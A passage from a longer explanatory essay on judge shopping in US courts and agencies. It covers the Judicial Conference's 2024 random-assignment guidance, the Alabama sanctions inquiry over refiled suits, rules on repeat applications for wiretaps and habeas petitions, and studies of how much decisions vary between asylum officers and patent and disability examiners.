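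Randomly assigning judges deters judge shopping only if plaintiffs have to keep the judge they are assigned. In *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, Fackrell (2026) describes how some plaintiffs in Chicago's federal court who are assigned an unwelcome judge drop most of the defendants, then refile against those defendants to get another random assignment.

### Bankruptcy, where the debtor chooses

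A large company in financial trouble has an even wider choice of courts. Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law lets a business keep operating while it renegotiates its debts. A company can file for Chapter 11 where it is incorporated, where it has its main offices or assets, or where an affiliated company already has a case. A company incorporated in Delaware can file there even if it does all its business in Ohio. If it prefers Houston, it can have a subsidiary based there file first and then file there too.

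In a bankruptcy the debtor chooses the court, and the lenders, suppliers and employees it owes have to live with the choice, as a defendant does with the plaintiff's choice in a lawsuit. Ganglmair and colleagues list Chapter 11 among the fields where earlier research found that judge shopping concentrated cases. But nobody has run a test like the one on Waco for the courts in Houston and Delaware, so it is harder to tell how much debtors gain from a particular judge and how much from a court with long experience of large cases.

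### The policy of March 2024

The national debate began over the concentration of patent suits in Waco. In November 2021 Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, complained about it to Chief Justice John Roberts, who called for a study. The committee that conducted the study concluded that similar problems could arise in bankruptcy and other civil cases. Meanwhile, plaintiffs seeking nationwide orders against federal policies were filing in single-judge divisions, and the dispute became public.

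On March 12, 2024, the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, announced that certain civil suits should go to a judge drawn from the whole district, regardless of the division where the plaintiff files. The Conference's *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in District Courts* (2024) defines these as suits that seek to block or compel enforcement of a state law throughout a state, or of a federal law throughout the country. "Law" here includes regulations, policies and executive orders. The committee behind the policy reasoned that trying a case in the nearest courthouse matters less when the ruling will affect people far away.

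For other civil cases, including patent suits, the guidance suggests that courts avoid any practice that makes a case likely to go to a particular judge, unless there is a good reason for the case to be in that place. A court can draw judges from the whole district for every case or only for certain types, or it can have the judge of a single-judge division share cases with judges elsewhere.

The committee also considered that a plaintiff might evade the guidance by filing a local suit in Amarillo, getting the Amarillo judge, and then amending the suit to ask for a nationwide order. The guidance therefore recommends that a judge who receives such an amendment within 30 days, or before the case has made real progress, send the case back to be randomly reassigned among all the judges in the district.

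The guidance doesn't cover criminal cases because, according to the committee, they raise considerations of their own. The committee also didn't consider bankruptcy cases, whose assignment it said was still under study. A district can keep assigning all of a division's ordinary civil suits seeking money to one judge without departing from the policy, although the guidance advises against it.

No district has to comply with the policy. Many readers took the first announcement as a command, and Vox reported that plaintiffs challenging government policies would no longer be able to choose their judge. Three Republican senators, Mitch McConnell, John Cornyn and Tillis, promptly wrote to chief judges suggesting that they could ignore it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy* (2024). Tillis had co-signed the complaint about Waco less than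 three years earlier. When the guidance came out on March 15, a spokesperson for the courts said that it didn't limit any court's authority or discretion. Randy Crane, chief judge of the Southern District of Texas, told the ABA Journal that the policy "was not a mandate" (*U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*).

Later that month, the Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to adopt the voluntary rule. Filings in that district had done most to prompt the rule. Its chief judge, David Godbey, wrote to Senator Schumer that the judges' consensus was to leave case assignment as it was for now, Common Dreams reported. CNN asked the chief judges of the other Texas districts with single-judge divisions whether they planned any changes, and had received no answers by the time it published its report.

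### Proposals for a binding rule

Shanor and the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, had asked for a binding rule in September 2023, before the Conference acted. Their draft would require a court to assign a case at random among all the district's judges if a plaintiff sought an order that might reach beyond the district. A narrower version would apply only if at least one plaintiff was a government body, lived outside the division, or was an organization with members living outside it. The American Bar Association (ABA, 2023) made a similar recommendation for suits against state or federal laws, but a district would draw a new judge only if a party objected to the first one.

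Shanor's examples suggest that district-wide draws are practical even in large, thinly populated areas. The Northern District of New York and the Western District of Missouri, which are large and have many divisions, draw from all their judges for every civil case. Montana's federal court draws from nearly the whole district for election cases.

In December 2025 Judge Sarah Vance, who chairs the committee that drafts the federal rules of civil procedure, wrote that random assignment "remains under active review" and that the committee was still monitoring which districts had adopted the 2024 guidance (*Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, 2025). Her next report, dated May 6, recommended six rule changes for final adoption, none of which concerns case assignment (Vance, 2026). The committee had published all six for public comment the previous August, and no rule on case assignment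 had reached that stage by May 2026.

Congress could act without the committee. Bills introduced in 2023 would have given the federal court in Washington, D.C., which assigns all its cases at random, jurisdiction over every suit seeking to block a federal law. In July 2026 a Republican senator introduced a bill against judge shopping, but court observers doubted it would change much, as Bublé (2026) reported in *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect*.

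### The case for letting plaintiffs choose

Defenders of the present system rely on the statute. Congress let each district's judges divide its cases, and if they can't agree, a regional council of judges does it. National Review points out that the Judicial Conference never has this power. Congress also wrote the venue rules that let plaintiffs choose among districts, so a plaintiff who files in Amarillo is using an option the law gives her.

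Critics accept most of this argument but dispute the last step. Fackrell says plaintiffs may often choose their forum, but "they're not supposed to be able to choose their own judge". The venue rules give plaintiffs a choice of districts but don't entitle them to a particular judge. The defenders are right about the Conference's powers, which is why Shanor asked for a rule under a different statute, which authorizes national rules of procedure.

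The argument from expertise and speed is strongest in patent law, where suits are technical and slow. Albright knew the field and set early trial dates. After July 2022, the lottery gave similar suits to different judges, and Ganglmair and colleagues found that those assigned to Albright did get earlier trial dates. If courts may differ in quality, it seems odd to forbid people to prefer the better one.

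But the features that attract plaintiffs to a court don't necessarily make it a better court. A fast trial can spare a plaintiff the patent office's review of a doubtful patent, which doesn't help the defendant. The legal scholars Klerman and Reilly argue more broadly in *Forum Selling* that competition among courts rewards rules that favor plaintiffs, even if those rules make the results less accurate. Only plaintiffs decide where to file, so a judge who wants more cases of some kind has to attract them. Albright promoted his court in interviews and speeches and at conferences, and the local newspaper reported that he wanted Waco to become a hub for patent cases. Tillis and Leahy called the conduct surrounding the filings "unseemly and inappropriate".

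Filing counts alone cannot show how much of Waco's appeal was good service and how much was favoritism. If the measures of patent quality can be trusted, the cases that left Waco tended to involve weaker patents, which is evidence against the court's defenders. A plaintiff with a strong patent would also value speed, but she would have less to fear from another judge.

Defenders have a stronger argument about local judges. Roberts himself has written about the value of judges with ties to the communities they serve, and a district-wide draw can send a dispute between two neighbors in Amarillo to a judge who works hundreds of miles away. The critics' proposals mostly would not affect such disputes. The 2024 policy applies only to suits with statewide or nationwide effects, and Shanor's narrower version would leave even some of those with the local judge if all the plaintiffs live in the division.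 The argument for local judges is hard to make for a group that incorporated in Amarillo shortly before suing there over a drug sold across the country.

The last defense is that both parties shop for judges. National Review argues that the random-assignment policy would in practice affect a few divisions in Texas and Louisiana, where conservatives like to file. In some California and New York districts, the judges lean so heavily liberal that a liberal plaintiff can expect a friendly one even under random assignment.

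This objection identifies a real limit of random assignment. Suppose one judge in a district of ten would grant a particular order 95 percent of the time, the other nine would grant it 60 percent of the time, and the national average is 40 percent. Random assignment within the district cuts the plaintiff's chance from 95 to 63.5 percent. She still gains 23.5 percentage points over the national average by choosing the district, and no change to how the district assigns cases can remove that advantage. Similarly, in the Northern District of Texas, a conservative plaintiff who could no longer be sure of getting Kacsmaryk would still face a bench appointed almost entirely by Republican presidents.

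Critics can reply that the two kinds of advantage aren't equally harmful. When cases are assigned at random, the most extreme judge in a district hears only his share of them, and a plaintiff can't build a national strategy around one person's views. This answers the objection that the policy achieves nothing, but not the objection that it hurts one party more than the other. To remove the second advantage as well, Congress would have to limit the choice of district. The 2023 bills would have done this by giving these suits to the court in Washington, but the outcome of every challenge to federal policy would then depend on the makeup of that one court.

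## Court rulings on drawing a second judge

Random assignment keeps a plaintiff from picking a judge, but it also gives her a reason to try again when she dislikes the one she gets. The Chicago plaintiffs who drop defendants and refile are doing this. The second judge is also assigned at random, so each draw is fair on its own, but the plaintiff gains by deciding which draw to keep.

A plaintiff usually has to decide whether to seek another judge before she knows how the first will rule. Trosko could wait for the phone agent's refusal because it had no consequences for him. But a plaintiff who waits for a final judgment and loses can only appeal, because a rule called claim preclusion bars her from bringing the same claim against the same defendant again in any court. She can still seek another judge between the assignment and the judgment, when she knows the first judge's name and reputation.

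Suppose a district has five judges with the same grant rates as the five examiners in the earlier example, from 20 to 60 percent, and the plaintiff knows each judge's rate. If she files once, her chance of success is 40 percent. If she can dismiss and refile once, she keeps either of the two most lenient judges and refiles if she draws either of the two strictest, which raises her chance to 46 percent. If she files five copies at once and keeps the one assigned to the most lenient judge, her chance is about 56 percent, close to the 60 percent she would have if she could choose her judge.

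### Several copies of one suit

Geoffrey Fieger, a Michigan trial lawyer, filed several nearly identical suits and kept the one assigned to a judge he preferred. In *In re Fieger* (1999), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, upheld sanctions against him for this. Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock (2023) cite the case in *Final Report of Inquiry* for its procedure, in which three trial judges appointed an independent lawyer to prosecute the matter and held a hearing before they punished him.

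When one lawyer files near-identical complaints, the filings are strong evidence that he is seeking extra chances at a favorable judge, because they have no other obvious use. A lawyer's motive for dropping a single suit is less clear, since he may have found a mistake in it or his client may have changed her mind. A court has to find out why he dropped the suit to determine whether he was seeking a different judge, and in Alabama that took almost three years.

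### One week in Alabama

In April 2022 Alabama made it a felony, effective May 8, to prescribe puberty blockers or hormones to minors as gender-transition treatment. Two teams of lawyers had been preparing to challenge the law. In *Boe v. Marshall* (2025), an order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, Judge Liles Burke describes how each team chose where to sue.

One team, led by the National Center for Lesbian Rights and the Birmingham law firm Lightfoot, Franklin & White, chose the Northern District of Alabama. Asaf Orr, one of the team's lawyers, testified that they had considered which judges sat in each district and how those judges would respond to their claims. They also chose the district because most of their plaintiffs lived there. The other team, led by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), planned to file in the Middle District and mark its suit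 as related to *Corbitt*, a driver's license case in which Judge Myron Thompson had ruled for transgender plaintiffs.

Proctor and colleagues reconstructed what happened next from the court's records. The first team's suit was called *Ladinsky* and the ACLU team's suit *Walker*.

| Date in April 2022 | *Ladinsky* | *Walker* |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 8 | Plaintiffs file in the Northern District after closing time | |
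| Monday 11 | The lot falls on Judge Manasco, who steps aside, then on a magistrate judge | Plaintiffs file in the Middle District and mark the suit as related to *Corbitt* |
| Tuesday 12 | | The lot falls on Chief Judge Marks; plaintiffs ask for Thompson instead |
| Wednesday 13 | | Marks asks why she shouldn't send the case to the Northern District |
| Thursday 14 | Not all parties accept the magistrate judge; the lot falls on Judge Axon | Plaintiffs withdraw their request for Thompson |
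| Friday 15 | 4:41 p.m.: Axon transfers the case to Burke. 6:33 p.m.: plaintiffs dismiss it | Marks transfers the case, and the lot falls on Burke. 6:24 p.m.: plaintiffs dismiss it |

The lawyers caused few of these changes. Axon was four days into a criminal trial that she expected to last more than two weeks, and she gave up *Ladinsky* for efficiency. All the lawyers later testified that they hadn't known about her trial. *Walker* had been randomly assigned to Burke, but another judge sent him *Ladinsky*, a difference that mattered later.

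The ACLU's team gave up. The other team found new plaintiffs and sued again in the Middle District, but that case also went to Burke. The lawyers had rated their chances before him as "slim to none" and had used up a week of a very short timetable trying to avoid him. He held three days of hearings and granted the emergency order they wanted. One ruling isn't enough to tell how lenient he was in general.

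### The inquiry and the sanctions

On April 18 Burke wrote that the dismissals might be evidence of judge shopping, and the chief judges of Alabama's three federal districts convened a panel of Proctor, Watkins and Beaverstock to investigate. The panel held five hearings and took sworn testimony from all 39 lawyers in the three cases. In October 2023 it concluded that eleven of the lawyers had deliberately tried to get around random assignment.

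In February 2025 Burke publicly reprimanded three of the eleven lawyers. He removed Melody Eagan and Jeffrey Doss, both of Lightfoot, from the case and referred them to the state bar, but he didn't suspend them from practicing in the Middle District. He imposed a $5,000 fine on Carl Charles, who worked for the gay and transgender rights group Lambda Legal, and referred him to federal prosecutors.

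Charles had been on the ACLU's team, which never refiled. Burke sanctioned him for what he told the panel about a call to Thompson's chambers. According to the order, he testified four times that he hadn't made the call, then admitted that he had. Burke sanctioned only Eagan and Doss for trying to draw another judge. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers for 'malignant practice'* reports that Burke sanctioned these three because they had refused to accept responsibility or to apologize sincerely. It also reports that Charles denies any intentional misrepresentation and that all three lawyers' employers stood by them.

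Prosecutors charged Charles in an indictment unsealed in September 2025. Reuters' *LBGTQ rights lawyer indicted for lying during Alabama 'judge shopping' inquiry* (2025) called the charges rare. He pleaded not guilty to a single count of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Indicted for False Statement in Judge Shopping Probe* (2025). The case had been dismissed by June 2026, according to a defense filing cited in Bloomberg Law's *Judge-Shopping Indictment in Alabama Dropped in Sealed Order* (2026). Arnold (2026), in *Ala. Judge Shopping Case Dismissed, But Docs Sealed For Year*, reported that the judge was keeping the motion behind the dismissal under seal for a year, so the public doesn't know why the prosecution ended. Because the charge was for making a false statement and not for drawing a second judge, its dismissal doesn't settle whether lawyers may draw one.

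### What the right to dismiss covers

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 41 lets a plaintiff end her own suit by filing a notice before the other side serves an answer or a motion for summary judgment, which is a request to decide the case without a trial. She doesn't need the judge's permission or a reason. After the first such dismissal, she can sue again unless her notice provides otherwise. Both Alabama teams used this rule.

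The three lawyers appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia. Law360's running list of its reports on the appeal, *Carl Charles, et al v. Attorney General, State of Alabama, et al*, covers the arguments. In July 2025 the lawyers criticized the process that led to their sanctions as nearly unprecedented. A week later seven law professors supported them, arguing that federal law doesn't forbid judge shopping and that the sanctions could frighten off lawyers, especially those who work for free. Maher (2026), in *Attys Rip Judge-Shopping Sanctions As Bid To 'Rewrite' Rules*, reported that in January 2026 two of the lawyers accused the judges of trying to "rewrite" the federal rules.

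Their argument from the text of Rule 41 is good. The rule contains no test of motive, and another appeals court has refused to add one. In *Wolters Kluwer v. Scivantage* (2009), lawyers had dismissed a suit in New York and refiled it in Massachusetts. The Second Circuit held that they could dismiss for any reason, and that wanting to avoid the judge didn't make the dismissal punishable. Proctor and colleagues cite the decision only to show that a court may hold a hearing about such a dismissal.

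The judges in Alabama answer that lawyers may not use their right to dismiss a case to manipulate how courts assign it. They rely on *In re BellSouth* (2003), an Eleventh Circuit decision about a company that hired a law firm where the assigned judge's nephew worked. If the firm had stayed on the case, the judge would have had to step aside and the company would have drawn another one. The Eleventh Circuit let the firm's disqualification stand and called such schemes "a threat to the orderly administration of justice". Burke ruled that *BellSouth* is controlling and that Rule 41 doesn't permit judge shopping. On this view, the dismissals in Alabama validly ended the two suits, but the court could still discipline lawyers who had filed the dismissals in bad faith.

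Trial judges in Alabama must follow *BellSouth* but not *Wolters Kluwer*. But BellSouth was a defendant, so the Eleventh Circuit didn't have to decide what happens when lawyers do something a federal rule expressly allows. The appeal could depend on whether that difference matters.

*Judge-Shopping Sanctions Order Must Stand, 11th Circ. Told* (Boysen, 2025) reports that the lawyers claimed they only wanted a randomly assigned judge, but the Alabama judges rejected this claim. It has some basis for Eagan and Doss, whose case was randomly assigned to Axon and then transferred to Burke. But if they objected only to the non-random transfer, they didn't need to change districts and find new plaintiffs before telling a court about it. One lawyer also admitted that they had tried "to game the system." Even if the second judge were chosen at random, the procedure as a whole would not be random, because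 the lawyers discarded the first judge after learning who he was.

The last entry in Law360's list is the filing of January 30, 2026, and the list shows no decision.

### Sending the case back

The Alabama inquiry involved three judges and 39 lawyers, and 34 months passed between the dismissals and the sanctions. A court can avoid most of that work and delay by ensuring that plaintiffs gain nothing from drawing a second judge, because it then does not have to investigate why they wanted one.

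The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Local Rule LR 83.11* sends a suit back to its first judge if the plaintiff drops it and later refiles it in the same district, even at another courthouse. The district assigns civil cases by lot in Detroit, but in Bay City they go to the judge who regularly sits there. A plaintiff who files in Bay City, dismisses the suit and refiles in Detroit gets the Bay City judge again. In the example with five judges, such a rule brings the plaintiff's chance back down from 46 percent to 40 percent.

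The same Michigan rule treats copies of a suit as companion cases, which it defines as cases with substantially similar evidence, or with the same or related parties and the same underlying events. When two judges notice that they have companion cases, the later case moves to the judge with the earlier case number, if that judge agrees. If the transfers go through, someone who files five copies of a suit gets only the first judge drawn. Dropping some of the copies doesn't change this, because a case can still be a companion after it has ended.

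Both parts of the rule work only if someone notices the connection between the cases. The plaintiff's lawyer must report earlier and companion cases on a form when filing, so the information comes from the person with the most reason to withhold it. A false answer is risky because the defendant knows about the earlier suit and has good reason to mention it.

A related-case rule can also help a plaintiff choose a judge. The ACLU's team marked *Walker* as related to *Corbitt* because it wanted Thompson to hear the case. The form was meant for related pending cases, and Thompson's court had closed *Corbitt* more than a year earlier, although the state's appeal was still pending. In the Eleventh Circuit's *BellSouth* case, the trial court looked into whether the plaintiffs' lawyers had falsely claimed a connection to steer their suit to a particular judge. A looser definition of "related" catches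 more copies, but it also gives a plaintiff more old cases to point to when she wants a judge who once ruled for someone like her. A court can reduce this problem by first assigning cases by lot and then moving one only if the judges agree that it belongs with another. Marks's court assigned *Walker* by lot even though the form listed it as related.

Rule 41 itself limits repeated dismissals in every federal court. If a plaintiff has already dismissed a suit on the same claim, in federal or state court, a second dismissal by notice counts as a judgment against her on the merits, and she can't sue on that claim again. She can therefore draw a second judge this way, but not a third. The rule also lets the court order her to pay the costs of the first suit and pause the new one until she does. This makes a second draw more expensive, but the court doesn't have to order payment, and the costs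 may be small if the first suit lasted only a week.

None of these rules would have stopped the Alabama lawyers. Michigan's rule covers suits refiled in the same district, and they moved to another one. Rule 41 allows the first dismissal, and the new plaintiffs hadn't dismissed anything. Claim preclusion generally binds only the parties to the first case and those closely tied to them, so anyone else affected by a law can ask another judge to block it. The Alabama lawyers failed to get a different judge only because the new case went back to Burke, who was sitting in the Middle District by special designation.

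Governments can also exploit the gap between districts. The Justice Department had sent hospitals administrative subpoenas, which an agency issues itself, for information about transgender patients. Judges consistently blocked them, at least where they sought patients' identities. Law Dork's *Second federal judge blocks DOJ from getting trans minors' info* reports that the department then turned to grand jury subpoenas from the Northern District of Texas. In July 2026 Judge Casey Pitts in California barred it from using one to get such information from a children's hospital at Stanford. He wrote that the department wanted "to avoid another loss" by forcing the hospital and its patients to object in a friendlier court. A refiling rule couldn't have dealt with this, because the department had changed both the court and the type of request. Pitts could act because the patients sued and told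 him about the earlier rulings.

### Requests with no opponent present

When investigators ask a judge for permission to tap a phone, the suspect can't know about the request, so if another judge has already refused it, no one present has an interest in saying so.

The federal wiretap statute, 18 U.S.C. 2518, requires applicants to include in every application a full statement of all earlier applications, to any judge, that involved any of the same people, facilities or places, and of what the judge did with each. Investigators can't avoid this duty by rewording the application, because it depends on the people, facilities and places involved. But it covers only the earlier applications that the officials authorizing and making the new one know about.

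A second judge can still approve the order after disclosure, so investigators can get it if the first judge wrongly refused. The statute also lets the government appeal a refusal.

Surveillance for foreign intelligence has stricter rules. Eleven federal judges sit on the special court that hears these requests, and the target almost never learns of a request. Under 50 U.S.C. 1804, an application must list earlier applications involving the same people, facilities or places, and the outcome of each. Under section 1803, no single judge of the court may hear an application that another has denied. The judge who denies it must immediately write down every reason, and the government can then take the record to a court of review, whose judges can read those reasons.

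The ban covers only "the same application". If the government adds new facts, it can submit a different one, and a second judge will need the list of earlier attempts to see how much is new. The ban also does not cover a draft that the government withdraws before a judge has denied it.

The law is looser for ordinary search warrants. In *United States v. Pace* (1990), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, doesn't by itself stop investigators from going to a second magistrate after the first turns them down. The person whose home they search can challenge the warrant only after the search. A wiretap can record months of private conversations before anyone can challenge it, which is a good reason to make wiretap applicants disclose more.

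### Habeas corpus, from judge to judge

Prisoners were once freer to take a refused request to another judge than prosecutors are now. A writ of habeas corpus orders a jailer to bring a prisoner before a court and justify holding him. In England, a prisoner could take the same petition to one judge after another until one granted it. In 1928 the Privy Council, then the highest court for Britain's colonies, confirmed this right in the case of Eshugbayi Eleko, a Nigerian chief whom the colonial government had deported. Each judge had to consider the petition on its merits, whatever the others had decided.

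Courts deliberately let prisoners petition one judge after another, which made sense while prisoners had no proper way to appeal. If one judge wrongly refused to free a prisoner, only another judge could correct the mistake. A wrongful refusal could also keep someone unlawfully imprisoned for years, which was far worse than a judge spending an afternoon on a hopeless petition.

English courts began to block repeat petitions in the late 1950s, in a series of cases brought by a prisoner named Hastings. They ruled that a refusal by one panel of High Court judges counted as a refusal by the whole High Court, so other panels didn't have to hear the same petition again. Parliament went further in the Administration of Justice Act 1960. Section 14 bars a second application on the same grounds, to the same judge or any other, unless the prisoner has fresh evidence. Section 15 gave prisoners a right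 to appeal against a refusal, which was a better way to correct mistakes than applying to another judge.

The United States took a similar path but ended with a harsher rule. In *Salinger v. Loisel* (1924) the Supreme Court held that an earlier refusal didn't automatically defeat a new petition, but that a judge could give the refusal weight. The Court pointed out that prisoners could by then appeal, which weakened the old reason for ignoring earlier refusals. In 1996 Congress replaced much of that discretion with fixed limits. Under 28 U.S.C. 2244, a federal court must dismiss any claim that a state prisoner already made in an earlier federal petition. He can bring a new claim only if it depends on a new constitutional rule that the Supreme Court has applied to past cases, or on facts that he couldn't have found earlier with reasonable effort and that strongly indicate his innocence. A panel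 of three appeals judges must first find that his petition appears to meet these conditions, and he can't appeal its decision.

Fresh evidence is therefore much less likely to get a prisoner a second hearing in an American court than under the wording of the English act. An American prisoner whose first judge wrongly rejected a sound claim has to win on appeal, because the prisoner can no longer take that claim to a new judge. Congress accepted some wrongful refusals in exchange for fewer petitions and more certainty that a conviction would stand.

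Even a prisoner who is allowed to file again might not get a new judge. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan sends every later petition against the same conviction or sentence to the judge who handled the first, whatever grounds it raises. That judge knows the file and can quickly see what has changed, but she may also want to defend her earlier refusal.

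## Examiners: natural experiments and application records

Patent holders left Waco once they could no longer count on getting Judge Albright, so they evidently thought the judge mattered. Court filings are a poor guide to how much he mattered, because plaintiffs with different kinds of cases pick different judges. Agencies that examine applications provide better evidence. Many of them assign applications to examiners in an order unrelated to the merits, and they decide so many that even modest differences in leniency can be distinguished from chance.

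### How a lottery reveals leniency

Suppose an office randomly assigns 200 applications to each of two examiners, so that both get about the same mix of strong and weak files. If the first grants 120 and the second grants 60, they are almost certainly applying the rule differently. If applicants had chosen their examiners, the same gap could mean that people with strong files preferred the first examiner.

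Random assignment makes examiners comparable only when the office could have given them the same applications. A patent examiner who handles batteries would never receive a software application, so researchers compare examiners within one team and one year.

To check whether an examiner's grant rate reflects a lasting habit, researchers calculate it from all but one of the examiner's files and test whether it predicts the result in the remaining file. If they included that file, a grant in it would itself make the examiner look slightly more lenient.

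This method captures between-person variation but not occasion variation, because an examiner normally decides a given file only once.

### Asylum officers and immigration judges

People who apply for asylum in the United States on their own initiative first have an interview at a regional asylum office. Clerks there assign cases to officers at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analyzed 133,000 decisions by 884 officers over seven years. It included only applicants from eleven countries whose nationals often win asylum, so that an officer wouldn't look strict just for having many hopeless cases.

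An officer counted as an outlier if her grant rate differed from her office's average by more than half of that average. In an office that grants 40 percent of applications, for example, an outlier grants less than 20 percent or more than 60 percent. The government identified the eight offices only by letter.

| Office | Outliers among officers | Average grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| H | 51% | 26% |
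| G | 35% | 38% |
| F | 22% | 52% |
| E | 18% | 26% |
| B | 11% | 39% |
| C | 9% | 56% |
| A | 6% | 35% |
| D | 2% | 62% |

This measure makes officers less likely to count as outliers in offices with high average grant rates. An officer in office D is an outlier only if they grant less than 31 percent or more than 93 percent of cases, while the cutoffs in office H are 13 and 39 percent. But this doesn't explain all the differences between offices, since A and G have nearly the same average and G has six times the share of outliers. Luck also explains little of the result in office H. An officer there who decided only 50 cases, the minimum for inclusion, would have about a 4 percent chance of being an outlier by luck alone.

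The gaps remain when all the applicants come from one country. In one office, the share of Chinese applicants granted asylum ranged from 0 to 68 percent, depending on the officer. In the Miami immigration court, Colombians had a 5 percent chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88 percent chance before another.

Supervisors reviewed every asylum officer's decision before its release, but this evidently didn't remove the differences between officers. A supervisor who reads one file at a time can approve both a strict refusal and a generous grant because each seems defensible.

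Cases before immigration judges differ in more ways than nationality, so in 2008 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adjusted for other factors that affect the outcome. In 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times more likely to get asylum from the most lenient judge than from the strictest.

Judges differed just as widely in more recent decisions. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a nonprofit project that analyzes government records, covers six years of decisions up to August 2025. In San Francisco, the most lenient judge granted 97.1 percent of asylum requests and the strictest granted 4.8 percent. In New York, the figures were 92.4 and 2.6 percent.

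Those six-year averages overstate how differently two judges would treat the same case today, because grant rates fell steeply during the period. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports a national grant rate of over 50 percent earlier in Biden's term, 32 percent at its end and 5.5 percent in June 2026. A judge who heard most of her cases in 2022 would look more lenient than a colleague who heard most of his in 2026, even if both would decide any given case the same way.

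The administration fired some judges and others resigned. In total, 279 left over two fiscal years, compared with 735 in office at the start of that period. Among 130 judges who decided asylum cases in every year from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2026, three-quarters refused a larger share in the last year than in the first, by 33 percentage points on average. An applicant therefore can't look up a judge's leniency once and rely on it. With a national grant rate of 5.5 percent, judges who grant at least half of their cases can't account for more than 11 percent of decisions.

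Such differences give applicants a reason to shop, but they don't prove that anyone does. In Miami, a clerk randomly assigned the Colombians to the 5 percent judge. An applicant has more influence over which office gets her case, since that generally depends on where she lives. Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions* reports that in fiscal year 2020 the Houston office granted none of the 14 Nicaraguan applications it decided, while asylum offices nationally granted 44 percent. If each application had a 44 percent chance of being granted, 14 refusals in a row would happen about once in 3,000 times.

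But people aren't randomly assigned to live in Houston, so its 14 applicants may have had weaker cases. TRAC gives the same warning about judges in different cities, since the one who seems stricter may have received fewer valid claims. Even if Houston is stricter, showing that people shop would require evidence that they move, or claim to have moved, to avoid it.

### Patent examiners

A patent application describes an invention and sets out claims, the sentences that define what others may not copy. An examiner at the US patent office searches earlier patents and publications (the "prior art") to see whether the invention is new and not obvious. The office sends each application to an art unit, a team that covers one technology, and the team's supervisor gives it to an examiner.

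In *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (2012), Lemley and Sampat asked roughly two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how supervisors assign applications to examiners. Most supervisors used the last digit of the application's serial number. The office issues those numbers in sequence, so neither the applicant nor the supervisor can use this method to steer an application to a particular examiner.

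They then followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001. By June 2008, 72 percent had become patents. Examiners with at least eight years at the office granted applications 11 percentage points more often than those with less than two years. The patents they granted were also 13 points more likely to have been approved without an earlier rejection. They added nearly two fewer earlier patents to the record of each patent they granted, compared with an average of about six. *Examiner Characteristics and the Patent Grant Rate* (Lemley and Sampat, 2009), an earlier version of the work, compared examiners by the share of the prior art they found themselves. Replacing examiners who found an unusually small share with those who found an unusually large share would lower the grant rate by about 8 points.

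The veteran examiners might have received better applications, so Lemley and Sampat looked at 2,761 inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe. American veterans were more likely than beginners to grant a patent when the European Patent Office had rejected the application, but experience made no clear difference when the European office had granted one.

Whether those extra patents were mistakes depends on how far one trusts the European office. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat it as a gold standard, because critics accuse it of laxity too. *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* (Schuster 2023) assumes that the European decisions are correct and concludes that strict American examiners are more often right. That conclusion follows partly from the method, because the Americans patented 60 percent of the applications that Europe rejected, so an American examiner who simply refused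 more often would agree with Europe more often. But the 2001 applications give Schuster some independent support. The stricter beginners refused more of the inventions that Europe rejected without clearly refusing more of those it accepted, whereas merely harsh examiners would have refused more of both.

Sorting examiners by experience understates how much individuals differ, because two veterans may disagree. In *Luck/Unluck of the Draw*, the law professor Tu describes an examiner whose office sign announced a "0% allowance rate" with a smiley face. Tu later confirmed the figure. He also counted the patents that each examiner issued over about a decade. In one large division, 12 percent of examiners issued about half of the patents, some 562 each, while another 17 percent issued fewer than three each. These counts don't measure leniency, because Tu had no data on how many applications each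 examiner received, and an examiner who left after a few months would also have issued very few patents.

An examiner's leniency affects what kind of patent an applicant gets, as well as whether she gets one. Schuster finds that patents from lenient examiners tend to have broader claims and to be worth more. Their owners are more willing to pay the fees that keep them in force, and the owner's share price rises more when the office grants them. In the terms used earlier, a lenient examiner raises both p, the chance of a yes, and V, its value. Schuster also finds that experience doesn't reliably make examiners agree more. There is some evidence that experienced examiners agree more about whether an invention is new, but they differ more about whether it is obvious.

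Patent buyers can also profit from leniency without having chosen an examiner. *Crafting Intellectual Property Rights* (Feng and Jaravel, 2020) finds that firms whose business is asserting patents overwhelmingly buy patents granted by lenient examiners. These firms choose after applications have been randomly assigned to examiners and decided, and anyone can look up the results.

### Disability examiners

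In the United States, state agencies make the first decision on claims for federal disability insurance. In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) matched claims to the examiners who decided them and used differences in the examiners' approval rates as a natural experiment. They estimated that for 23 percent of applicants, the choice of examiner could determine whether they got benefits.

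"Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?" used differences in examiners' leniency to estimate how benefits affect employment. Among applicants whose award depended on the examiner, employment would have been 28 percentage points higher if they had never received benefits. Benefits had no effect on employment for those with the most severe impairments. So examiners disagree mainly about people whose ability to work is in doubt, and for those people, which examiner they get has large consequences.

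The 23 percent estimate also implies that more than three-quarters of applicants would get the same decision from a lenient examiner as from a strict one, so choosing an examiner wouldn't help them. An examiner's grant rate doesn't identify those applicants, so someone who knew that her examiner was strict still wouldn't know whether that affected her outcome.

### When the lottery is not quite random

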